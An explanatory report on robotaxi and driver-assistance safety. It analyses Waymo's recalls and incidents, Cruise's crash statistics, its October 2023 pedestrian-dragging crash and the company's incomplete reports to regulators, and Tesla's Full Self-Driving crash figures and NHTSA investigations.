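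The difference in speed matters because impact energy depends on the square of the speed, which makes the energy 82% lower at 6 mph than at 14 mph. If both drivers braked at 8 m/s², the difference in speed would come from the human driver starting to brake about a quarter of a second later. An automated system could plausibly react that much faster.

But the comparison appears to assume that the human driver would also have approached at 17 mph. For a given braking force and distance, braking reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. In the Waymo's case that was at least

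17² − 6² = 253

The square of 15 is only 225, so a car approaching at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the same point. This calculation is rough because the girl was moving and the published speeds are approximate, but driving 2 mph slower might have prevented the collision. An attentive driver might have slowed that much near a school at drop-off time, or might have driven at the 25 mph limit and hit the girl much harder.

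NHTSA is investigating this choice of speed. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (NHTSA, 2026) notes that other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency is examining whether the car was appropriately cautious, how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, and what the car did after the impact. If Waymo's account is right, the car detected the girl promptly, and any failure was in deciding how fast to drive before she appeared. NTSB's preliminary findings confirm the approach speed and the braking, but don't give an impact speed or a probable cause.

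KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that federal records contain one earlier case of a Waymo making contact with a child. Unlike the school-bus violations, the Santa Monica collision counts towards Waymo's crash rate, but only as one more injury crash. The rate would be the same if the car had approached at 25 mph and injured the girl slightly more.

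### Poles, chains and floodwater

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) explains that the perception system gave the pole a "low damage score". The map also lacked a hard edge between the pole and the drivable part of the alley, and there was nothing else near the pole for the car to avoid. The software had evidently detected an object, because it assigned a score, but it underestimated the damage a collision would cause.

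Waymo corrected the software and the map in 672 cars. *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a commentary on the recall, asks how such a score passed peer review, simulation and road testing. This is a good question because utility poles are common and stationary.

A year later, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars over collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Its cars had 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none with injuries. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to either "the manner in which the object was detected" or how the system responded. Poor detection is a plausible cause for chains, which are thin enough to fall largely between two rows of lidar points, but Waymo does not say how many of the collisions involved an undetected chain.

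Waymo finished installing the corrected software more than four months before it filed this recall. In July 2025, NHTSA closed its investigation into 22 reports of collisions and unexpected behaviour, citing two recalls and taking no further action (Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, 2025).

The clearest example of a bad decision is in Waymo's May 2026 recall over floodwater. An empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove into it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation cars. As a temporary remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain to exclude times and places where fast roads were likely to flood, but this did not improve how the cars decide what to do when they detect water.

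| Incident | Most likely failure | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| **School buses, autumn 2025** | Understanding and decision | How often it happened per bus encountered |
| **School bus in Austin, January 2026** | Wrong answer from a remote agent | Why the car and the agent missed the signals |
| **Phoenix ramp closures, April 2026** | Detection or understanding | Whether the cars read the signs |
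| **Bay Area construction, May 2026** | Understanding, decision or both | Which applied to each car |
| **Highway 101, November 2026** | Unknown | The cause and the cars' speeds |
| **Police traffic break, November 2026** | Probably understanding | What the software took the patrol vehicles to be doing |
| **Child in Santa Monica** | Possibly the choice of speed | The investigators' conclusions |
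| **Utility pole** | Understanding, with a map error | Why testing did not reveal it |
| **Chains and gates** | Detection or decision | The cause of each collision |
| **Floodwater** | Decision | Why the software judged it acceptable to continue |

Lidar and radar would not have helped much in the cases with a known cause, because the cars had already detected the bus, the pole and the water. The sensors may still have prevented other incidents, which would leave mainly failures of judgement in the recalls. Waymo also writes its own recall reports, and because they use phrases such as "and/or", outsiders cannot check how it classified the failures.

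### How crash rates can be low while violations continue

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. A car can break a rule many times without adding to its crash count, because most violations do not end in a collision. Suppose Waymo's cars passed 1,000 stopped school buses and one of those passes injured a child. Waymo's total would rise from 182 injury crashes to 183, and the reduction would still be 82%.

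The lack of collisions is also weak evidence that passing the buses was safe. Schools in Austin and Atlanta together recorded 25 violations. Even if one pass in nine led to a collision, 25 passes would still have about a 5% chance of producing none. Nobody believes the risk is that high, but 25 passes without a collision are too few to show that it is low enough.

Waymo's comparison also covers only surface streets, so the 82% figure would leave out a construction worker hit by a robotaxi in a closed freeway lane.

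Waymo's cars share their software, so they are more likely than human drivers to repeat one another's mistakes. If one car mishandles a road closure, the next can do the same, as seven cars did in the Bay Area on a single day. A rare fault could therefore cause several serious crashes before Waymo noticed it, and a long record without such crashes would give little warning. Shared software also lets Waymo correct every car within days, although the school-bus and freeway cases show that the first correction may not be enough.

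None of this proves that Waymo's cars break traffic rules more often than people do. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin on January 12, four of them after the Waymo stopped and before the remote agent answered. Before deciding on the December recall, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the recall report includes no figures on this. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped school buses each group encountered and the share it passed illegally.

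## What did Cruise's crash record and its October 2023 crash show?

Cruise reported 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers over its first million driverless miles, but an outside study put its crash rate at almost four times Uber's. On October 2, 2023, one of its robotaxis ran over a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped for a moment, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

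### The first million driverless miles

Cruise completed its first million miles without a human driver in February 2023, after 15 months, almost all of it in San Francisco. Cruise counted 36 collisions. In five of them, a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user touched a stationary Cruise car, and nobody reported an injury. One of the 36 led to a reported injury. A Cruise car was turning left when it collided with an oncoming car that went straight on from a turn-only lane, at more than 40 mph in a 25 mph zone. The police held the other driver responsible, but Cruise recalled its software to make its cars drive more defensively.

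Cruise revised its comparison with human drivers in *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* (September 2023). The last column below gives the number of Cruise collisions that the revised percentages imply.

| | Human ride-hailing drivers, per million miles | Cruise, first claim | Cruise, revised claim | Implied Cruise collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All collisions** | 64.9 | −54% | −65% | About 23 |
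| **Collisions to which the driver or system contributed most** | 32.5 | −92% | −94% | About 2 |
| **Collisions with "meaningful risk of injury"** | 11.8 | −73% | −74% | About 3 |

Cruise counted 23 collisions rather than 36 because it tried to leave out contacts too light for a human driver to report. Its sensors could detect the tap of a hand, so some adjustment was necessary, but Cruise itself set the threshold. With all 36 collisions included, the reduction would be about 45%.

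Cruise's reported reduction in collisions grew from 54% to 65% because the new estimate of the human rate was higher, not because its cars were driving more safely. Cruise first used a rough human rate of one collision in just under 20,000 miles, or about 50 per million miles, and its own rate of 23 per million miles was 54% lower.

### The human ride-hailing benchmark

Public crash data suits this comparison poorly. *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023), from the University of Michigan's transportation research institute (UMTRI), explains that national files record where crashes happen but not how far people drive on each type of road. UMTRI therefore worked with Virginia Tech's transportation institute, General Motors and Cruise to measure ride-hailing drivers directly. They used 5.6 million miles of driving in San Francisco from 2016 to 2018, leaving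 out some faster roads.

The Michigan group monitored 1,149 cars and the Virginia Tech group 89, with some cars in both fleets. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, give rates of 36.2 crashes per million miles for the Michigan fleet and 50.5 for the Virginia Tech fleet. The combined estimate of 64.9 is higher than either because a statistical model that Cruise developed added crashes that each group's method had probably missed.

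A simple example shows how two counts can produce a higher total. Suppose one method detects eight crashes, another detects six, and four are on both lists. The second method found half of the first method's crashes, so its six are probably about half of the true total, which would be 12. But if researchers fail to recognise one of the four matches, the estimate becomes

8 × 6 / 3 = 16

Chen and Shladover suspect that Cruise's benchmark contains this kind of error. They also object that the researchers were highly confident in a crash rate for a small part of the city but used a higher rate for the whole city. Compared with the Michigan fleet's uncorrected rate, Cruise's 23 collisions would be a 36% reduction, and all 36 collisions would be no reduction. The uncorrected rate is probably too low, so the true reduction may lie between these results and Cruise's.

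The injury comparison is weaker. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* sets the threshold for "meaningful risk" at about 5 mph, based on what the Michigan recorders could measure. The two fleets had 66 crashes above that threshold. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, so many of the crashes above Cruise's threshold probably hurt nobody. Because Cruise had about three collisions in this category, chance alone could put the reduction anywhere between 25% and 95%.

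To compare responsibility for crashes, Cruise assumed that human drivers were the main contributor to half of their crashes, then judged its own cars' responsibility case by case. Koopman (Safe Autonomy, 2023) called the emphasis on fault a distraction, because good drivers also avoid crashes that other people would have caused. He also pointed out that the benchmark drivers were young men in leased cars, almost a third of them under 30, and that the study did not adjust for weather, time of day or congestion. The comparison makes sense if a Cruise car replaces an Uber, but it doesn't show that Cruise drove better than the average person.

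### Uber, Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco

Chen and Shladover, both at the University of California, Berkeley, used records that companies had filed with state and federal regulators. Their comparison included several companies' test vehicles with safety drivers aboard.

| | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | Crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uber, human drivers, 2020** | 139,048,544 | 2,158 | 15.5 | 24% |
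| **Supervised test vehicles, 2020–2022** | 9,206,603 | 145 | 15.7 | 16% |
| **Waymo, driverless, September 2022 to August 2023** | 994,842 | 14 | 14.1 | 0% |
| **Cruise, driverless, unpaid rides, March 2022 to August 2023** | 461,045 | 27 | 58.6 | 0% |
| **Cruise, driverless, paid rides, June 2022 to August 2023** | 266,021 | 17 | 63.9 | 12% |

Cruise's two services together had 44 crashes in 727,066 miles, or 60.5 per million. That is close to the human rate in Cruise's own benchmark and 3.9 times Uber's rate. The Uber figure is probably too low, because Uber drivers may not tell the company about every crash, while robotaxi operators then had to report even the slightest ones to NHTSA. The Michigan fleet's rate, also for ride-hailing in San Francisco, was more than twice Uber's. The Uber figure is also from 2020, when the pandemic made traffic unusual. Chen and Shladover had no better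 choice, because Lyft's data for that year was only 30% complete and both companies redacted much of their data for 2021.

The comparison between Cruise and Waymo is more informative, because both operated driverless cars in the same city under the same federal reporting rule. Cruise's crash rate was more than four times Waymo's. But the mileage used for Cruise seems too low, since Cruise said it had passed a million driverless miles six months before the study period ended. If some miles are missing but the crashes on them were counted, the calculated rate is too high. Even over a million miles, Cruise's 44 crashes would give a rate three times Waymo's, and that difference is too large to be due to chance. Differences in routes and hours could explain part of the gap.

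Both companies used lidar, radar and cameras, so this gap is evidence that having all three does not by itself produce a low crash rate. Cruise had two injury crashes, or 2.8 per million miles, compared with 3.7 for Uber, but two crashes are too few to show which was safer. Chen and Shladover concluded that the driverless samples were too small to determine whether automated cars were safer than people.

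### The crash of October 2, 2023

Cruise's (2024) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission gives the most detailed public account. It contains an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors had hired, and a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

At about 9:29 p.m., a Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street. After the light turned green, a pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise hit her.

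| Time | Event | Cruise's speed |
|---|---|---|
| **−2.9 s** | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| **−1.17 s** | She separates from the Nissan after tumbling over its bonnet and roof | 17.9 mph |
| **−0.78 s** | She lands in the Cruise's lane | 18.4 mph |
| **−0.25 s** | The Cruise begins to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| **0 s** | The Cruise hits her | 18.6 mph |
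| **+0.23 s** | Its left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| **+1.78 s** | It stops for less than a tenth of a second | 0 mph |
| **+1.83 s** | It starts to move again and drags her about 20 feet | Up to 7.7 mph |
| **+8.8 s** | It stops for good | 0 mph |

The Nissan's driver left the scene. The pedestrian was critically injured and trapped under the Cruise.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided the second impact, which came only 2.9 seconds after the first. People take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking would have taken more than a second after that.

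An automated system can react faster. Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided her if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact. The Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before that deadline, and the Cruise car sped up slightly in that time. Exponent nevertheless wrote that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the first impact, which is hard to reconcile with its own calculation. Stanford CIS (2024) noted that the published analysis was heavily redacted and that Exponent was known for working with defendants.

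### What the car sensed and what it concluded

Exponent found no hardware failure that could have contributed to the crash. For most of the sequence, the car had relevant sensor data but interpreted it incorrectly.

| Stage | What the sensors registered | What the software concluded |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the first impact** | The pedestrian and the Nissan, both tracked accurately | Neither would enter the Cruise's lane |
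| **As she fell** | Something in the space ahead | An unknown object, not accurately tracked |
| **At contact** | An impact, with only her raised leg in view of the relevant lidars | A collision with the side of the car |
| **With her under the car** | Her feet and lower legs, in a wide-angle camera image | No tracked person or object there |
| **During the dragging** | The left rear wheel turning differently from the others | A malfunction that required an immediate stop |

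A lidar had first detected the pedestrian 38 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, and the software had labelled her correctly. It had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. But when planning the car's route, it checked only whether either would cross the car's path, not what might happen if they hit each other. Exponent called this failure a contributing factor.

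The software's tracking of the pedestrian became intermittent within a second of the first impact. The collision-detection system used an object's last tracked position to work out where an impact had occurred. Her body was largely hidden from the lidars the system relied on, and the inaccurate track placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. Whether the software classified her as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage, because the system treated every object other than a vehicle as a person.

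Cruise had programmed different responses to different collisions. After a frontal collision with a person, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. After what its software classified as a side collision, it tried to reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in the outermost lane, away from traffic. It was already in that lane, but its map had mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position and the car drove on, causing further harm.

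The car finally stopped because it treated the mismatch between its wheels as a fault, but it had still not detected that someone was underneath. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

Poor visibility for the lidars and software errors both contributed to the crash. A camera recorded the pedestrian's legs throughout the dragging, but the software detected them only briefly and did not keep track of them. Another sensor would have helped only if the software had used its data when deciding whether it was safe to move.

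### What Cruise left out

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, including some who were about to brief officials. Quinn Emanuel found that the briefers planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", without mentioning the dragging. Connection problems probably kept the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California DMV from seeing the video clearly. When city transport, police and fire officials watched it without interruption that afternoon, they noticed the car move a second time and asked about it.

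Cruise's first two written reports also omitted the dragging. NHTSA required a description of events before, during and after the crash, but the first report ended with the impact. The paralegal who wrote it said he had not known about the dragging. In the ten-day report, Cruise repeated the account and stated that there were no updates. Cruise did not mention that the car had pulled the pedestrian forward until its third report, on November 3, after General Motors urged it to do so. Journalists saw a video that ended just before the Cruise car hit her, and Cruise never corrected the public account after learning about the dragging.

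The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing an "unreasonable risk to public safety" (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). Cruise then stopped driverless operation everywhere and recalled the driving systems in 950 vehicles. According to the recall report, its new software would have kept the car stationary after the first stop.

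Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that employees had intended to mislead regulators. Cruise accepted the findings and announced that its chief executive and several other leaders had left.

Cruise later admitted to more than Quinn Emanuel had concluded. In November 2024 the company resolved a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence the agency's investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, Claims Journal reported. Such an agreement lets a company avoid trial if it meets the prosecutors' conditions.

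Cruise had already agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million. Insurance Journal's *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident* (2024) describes further terms, including regular reports on Cruise's operations and quarterly meetings with the agency. Under the consent order, Cruise also confirmed that it had found and amended four crash reports that lacked details about its driving system. Studies based on the original reports may therefore have understated the system's role in those crashes.

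### One severe crash and an unfinished record

A single crash is weak evidence of how often such crashes happen. Quinn Emanuel described the October 2023 crash as the first injury to a pedestrian involving a Cruise vehicle in more than five million miles of driving, including miles with a safety driver. One such event over that distance is statistically compatible with a true rate from about one per 900,000 miles to about one per 200 million miles.

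However, one crash can reveal a defect that the whole fleet shares. Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles, Fortune (2023) reported. At that rate, a fleet driving four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would have such a crash every two and a half to 25 weeks.

The crash would barely have changed Cruise's published comparison. Adding it to the 23 collisions in the first million miles would have reduced Cruise's advantage from 65% to 63%. It might not have counted among the collisions in which Cruise was the main contributor, because the Nissan caused the first impact. The dragging, which the Cruise car caused, would not have counted as a separate collision.

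Nobody can establish whether Cruise would have become safer. It never resumed driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024. The corrected software never carried passengers without a driver, and no new mileage will narrow the uncertainty about injuries. Researchers can still study the old crash reports, but IIHS lacked the mileage to calculate a rate from them.

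## What is known about the safety of Tesla's supervised driver assistance?

Tesla reports about half as many airbag crashes per mile when its cars use Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as when people drive Teslas themselves on the same types of road. The figure measures the driver and the software together, and drivers choose when to switch the feature on, so it does not show how safely the software drives. NHTSA has three open investigations into Tesla's driver assistance. One, into crashes in glare, dust and similar conditions, directly concerns the cameras.

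### Miles per collision

Tesla began publishing detailed figures for Full Self-Driving in November 2025. Before that, it issued a short quarterly report on Autopilot, its simpler feature, which combines cruise control with automatic steering. Nedelea (2025) noted in *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More* that the October 2025 edition showed crashes rising for a third straight quarter.

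Tesla takes its definitions of "major" and "minor" collisions from a federal rule on crash recorders. A collision is major if the car's airbags or other single-use restraints deploy. It is minor if none deploy but the impact changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Tesla counts a collision against Full Self-Driving if the feature was active at any point in the five seconds before it.

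The first report listed 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles in North America, or one per 5.1 million miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). By spring 2026 the rate was one per 5.3 million miles, according to Electrek. The figures for the other groups come from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

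| Who was driving | Miles per major collision | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| **Full Self-Driving, with a human supervising** | 5.3 million | Spring 2026 |
| **A person, in a Tesla with active safety features** | 2.2 million | February 2026 |
| **A person, in a Tesla without them** | 855,000 | February 2026 |
| **Tesla's estimate for all US drivers** | 660,000 | February 2026 |

The distance for Full Self-Driving is eight times the national estimate but only 2.4 times the distance for people driving Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking and collision warnings.

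*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that in November 2026 the company was advertising nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers have. Based on the earlier national estimate, that would be about 5.9 million miles per collision. The newsletter also reports that non-highway driving rose from 36% of miles in the first report to 42% in the October 2026 report.

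*Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* reports one minor collision per 986,000 miles with Full Self-Driving and one per 178,000 miles for all US drivers. These figures probably describe driving off the highway, because they differ by a factor of 5.5, and Tesla claimed five times fewer minor collisions off the highway but seven times fewer overall. Tesla's more detailed 2025 data supports this reading, since it works out to one minor collision per 1.1 million miles off the highway and one per 1.7 million on all roads.

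### Full Self-Driving compared with other Teslas

The most useful figures come from evidence Tesla assembled for European regulators. They cover North America from January to October 2025 and are broken down by four types of road. Tesla says it spent several months checking the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, including which mode each car was in and whether any collision was recorded twice.

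| | Share of Full Self-Driving miles | Major collisions per million miles, Full Self-Driving | The same, people driving Teslas with active safety | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Highways** | 63% | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% (−34 to −54) |
| **Main through roads** | 11% | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% (−55 to −78) |
| **Busy town streets** | 22% | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% (−41 to −57) |
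| **Local streets** | 4% | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% (−21 to −55) |

Teslas using Full Self-Driving had 382 major collisions in 1.9 billion miles, 61% fewer per mile than the other Teslas, or 49% fewer after adjusting for the different mix of roads. Tesla reports 48% to 59% fewer minor collisions, depending on the type of road.

Tesla also compares Full Self-Driving with its older cars that lack active safety features, and reports 71% to 90% fewer major collisions with Full Self-Driving on roads other than highways. Much of that gap is also present when people drive without Full Self-Driving. On busy town streets, people driving the older cars had 1.48 major collisions per million miles, and people driving Teslas with active safety features had 0.76. That difference is about two-thirds of the total reduction on those streets.

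Tesla says collision rates with Full Self-Driving fell significantly between 2024 and 2025 on roads other than highways. For major collisions, its table supports this only for busy town streets, where the rate dropped from 0.67 to 0.38. The declines on the other two types of non-highway road could be due to chance, as could a 17% rise on highways.

The comparison with other Teslas avoids many problems because the same recorders measure both groups, but drivers choose when to use the feature. If they often take over in heavy rain or before an awkward junction, those harder miles count as manual driving. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvres, and that the results are not causal estimates. The Full Self-Driving group also contains only cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, whereas the manual group includes every Tesla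 with active safety features, so some of the difference may come from newer cars or the people who buy them.

### Criticisms and Tesla's defence

On June 16, 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA's administrator about these statistics, following a Reuters investigation. Their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), accuses Tesla of methods that "systematically inflate" the advantage of Full Self-Driving. It makes four main criticisms:

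- **Different crashes.** Tesla counts its own crashes by airbag deployment but estimates the national rate from crashes in which a vehicle needed towing.
- **Different cars.** The average American car is much older than the average Tesla and has fewer safety features.
- **A short window.** Tesla looks back five seconds for signs that Full Self-Driving was active, whereas the Standing General Order uses 30.
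- **Lost data.** A severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it.

The first criticism is well founded. Tesla divides national mileage by the number of vehicles involved in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed. If two cars collide, no airbag deploys and one car is towed, the crash adds two vehicles to the national count. But if one of those cars is a Tesla on Full Self-Driving, the crash adds nothing to Tesla's count of major collisions. The difference can be large. Among crashes involving a Waymo in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, the Waymo's own airbags deployed in only about a sixth.

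Tesla's national figure for minor collisions is even less reliable because it was estimated, not measured. Tesla took the ratio of minor to major collisions among people driving Teslas and applied it to the whole country. It used the same approach to split the national rate between highways and other roads.

Tesla defends the towing data as the closest match among the federal sources. Another national database consists mostly of milder crashes, with about 72% involving only property damage, and a third database covers only fatal crashes. Tesla also points out that many human drivers' crashes never reach police records. Its main defence is that the comparison within its own fleet is the "most direct and statistically valid" one and gives a result in the same direction.

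This answers the first two criticisms well, as they apply mainly to the national estimate. The loss of data may also matter less, since a crash that destroys the transmitter is missed whether or not Full Self-Driving was on. The five-second window is a bigger concern for the comparison within the fleet. If a driver switches the feature off and crashes eight seconds later, the crash is counted as manual driving.

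Tesla has not published the number of such crashes. If there were 100, moving them to the Full Self-Driving total would raise it from 382 to 482 and shrink the 49% reduction to about 36%. A 30-second window would also include crashes unrelated to the software, so neither window is clearly right. Tesla could show how much the choice matters by publishing the results for both.

Tesla's definitions also miss some of the worst crashes. A 2,000 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h loses only about 1.8 km/h from the impact, well below the 8 km/h threshold. If no restraint deploys, a fatal collision with a pedestrian might not count even as minor. Tesla acknowledges that data on deaths includes hard-to-detect crashes in which no restraint deployed. The same gap affects the data for Teslas driven manually, but the effect could be larger or smaller than with driver assistance.

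In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman called the November 2025 report "marketing puffery, and not a serious safety analysis". That is fair for the national comparison but too harsh for the later European data, which separates road types and lists what Tesla did not control for. Those results make it plausible that attentive drivers crash less with the feature on, in the conditions where they choose to use it. They are far from showing that the software is "10x safer" than a human, as Tesla's chief financial officer reportedly claimed.

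The senators also cited former Tesla workers who labelled training video and described cars hitting a concrete wall and nearly striking children. These accounts show that serious failures happen but not how often, because the workers saw only some of the fleet's driving. Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require reporting of mileage and of the methods behind public safety claims, a month after the agency had declined to add mileage to the order.

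### Federal crash reports in 2026

In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) found in NHTSA's files that Tesla reported 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, its highest monthly total. The total had been 135 in March, 207 in May and 209 in June. Four of the July crashes killed a total of seven people.

One of those crashes happened in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, shortly after midnight on July 12. A Model 3 being used for ride-hailing turned left across the path of a motorcycle, and the crash killed both people on the motorcycle and a passenger in the Tesla. State police said the Tesla had failed to yield. Tesla reported a speed of 20 mph and marked the driver assistance as "Verified Engaged".

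Lambert has matched other reports to local news, including one about a Tesla that crossed a median in New Jersey and killed a man, and another about a Model Y that killed a teacher while turning left in Batavia. *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) names Full Self-Driving in its headline, but its summary refers only to driver assistance, a term that also covers Autopilot. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases.

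The public crash reports rarely show which feature was on, because Tesla withholds the software version, the description of the crash and whether the car was within its operational design domain. Lambert (2026) calculated in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla had redacted 99.9% of its crash descriptions, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota had redacted almost none. Journalists can match some reports to known crashes because the location, vehicle model, time and speed remain visible.

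A crash can be reported as "engaged" whether or not the system caused it. Tesla has to report a serious enough crash even if a drunk driver ran into the Tesla while it waited at a red light with Full Self-Driving on. In other crashes, the Tesla's driver may have switched the system off 20 seconds earlier or overridden it with the accelerator, or the system may have made the fatal mistake. The missing description of the Upper Marlboro crash might show whether the software began the turn, whether it had detected the motorcycle, and what the driver did.

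The monthly totals also do not give a crash rate. They rose by 75% between March and July, but Tesla's customers were driving much more with Full Self-Driving. Electrek put the daily distance at 14 million miles at the start of 2026 and 29 million by late April. Dividing the crash reports by those miles would still be wrong, because the reports include Autopilot crashes while the mileage excludes Autopilot driving.

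Tesla accounts for about 85% of all Level 2 crash reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes, by Lambert's count. Lambert accepts that Tesla's cars probably drive more miles with assistance than any other maker's. Tesla's better data connections probably also raise its total, since Ford, for example, learned of many of its reported crashes only from drivers.

Motorhead argues that crashes are now rising faster than miles. NHTSA's files contained 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with an airbag deployment in the first nine months of 2026, 414 of them off the highway. Off-highway crashes had risen by 186% in a year and highway crashes by 160%. These increases are a reason for concern, but they do not prove that the software has become worse. More driving in towns would by itself raise the overall crash rate by about 7%, based on Tesla's 2025 figures. Proof would require separate monthly mileage for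 Autopilot and Full Self-Driving.

### Do drivers keep watching the road?

The safety of supervised driving depends on both the system and the driver. Suppose the system makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the driver fails to correct one in 500, resulting in one crash per 5 million miles. If better software makes a mistake only every 50,000 miles, but drivers relax and miss one in 100, the crash rate is the same, so it cannot show on its own which case applies.

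Tesla argues that its drivers remain attentive. On highways, its monitoring system recorded 0.44 signs of fatigue per 1,000 miles with Full Self-Driving and 1.34 when people drove themselves. The sample was fairly small, at 1.6 million miles with Full Self-Driving and 2.1 million without it. Less fatigue also doesn't prove that drivers are attentive, because a driver who is wide awake can still be looking at a phone.

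In Tesla's data, 2.5% of 513 million lane changes with Full Self-Driving came within seven seconds after a warning from the driver-monitoring system. That is about 13 million lane changes, and it excludes any lapses in attention that the camera missed. In a separate European test, more than 90% of drivers checked a mirror, window or screen before the car crossed the lane line. They were driving Tesla's engineering cars, so they may have been more careful than ordinary owners.

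In a long investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, covering every model it had equipped with Autopilot, because the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla issued a software update meant to strengthen those controls and make it clearer to drivers which mode the car was in.

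NHTSA closed investigation EA22002 on April 25, 2024 (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024), and the same day opened a query into whether the remedy for recall 23V838 worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and concerns from the agency's own tests. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse it. Tesla had updated 98.8% of the recalled cars by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), so any remaining problem is mostly with the remedy itself, not its distribution. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that NHTSA had closed the query.

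The Autopilot recall covered both cars with radar and later ones that relied on cameras, and the two fatal BlueCruise crashes of early 2024 also involved a system with radar. Adding a sensor does not remove the monotony and excessive trust that IIHS blames for drivers' lapses in supervision, and it could increase that trust by making the system more reliable.

It is still uncertain whether partial automation lowers crash rates at all. Tesla's own figures suggest that it does, but only an experiment or much better matching of trips could separate the feature's effect from its users' choices.

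### Crashes in reduced visibility

The NHTSA investigation most important to the debate over cameras began on October 17, 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes in poor visibility. On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The number of vehicles under investigation grew from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754.

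By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a suspected defect in the software that should detect when the cameras no longer have a clear view and warn the driver. Tesla developed this "degradation detection system" when it began to drop radar in 2021.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Full Self-Driving did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and "airborne obscurants" (fog or dust, for example), or did not warn the driver until immediately before the impact. The agency found further crashes in Tesla's responses. In each of these, the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

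A late warning is of little use. At 105 km/h a car travels 29 m every second, so a driver who needs two seconds to respond covers 58 m before starting to brake. Supervision protects best against mistakes that a person can easily notice, and it is a weaker backup when low sun or dust impairs both the cameras and the driver's vision.

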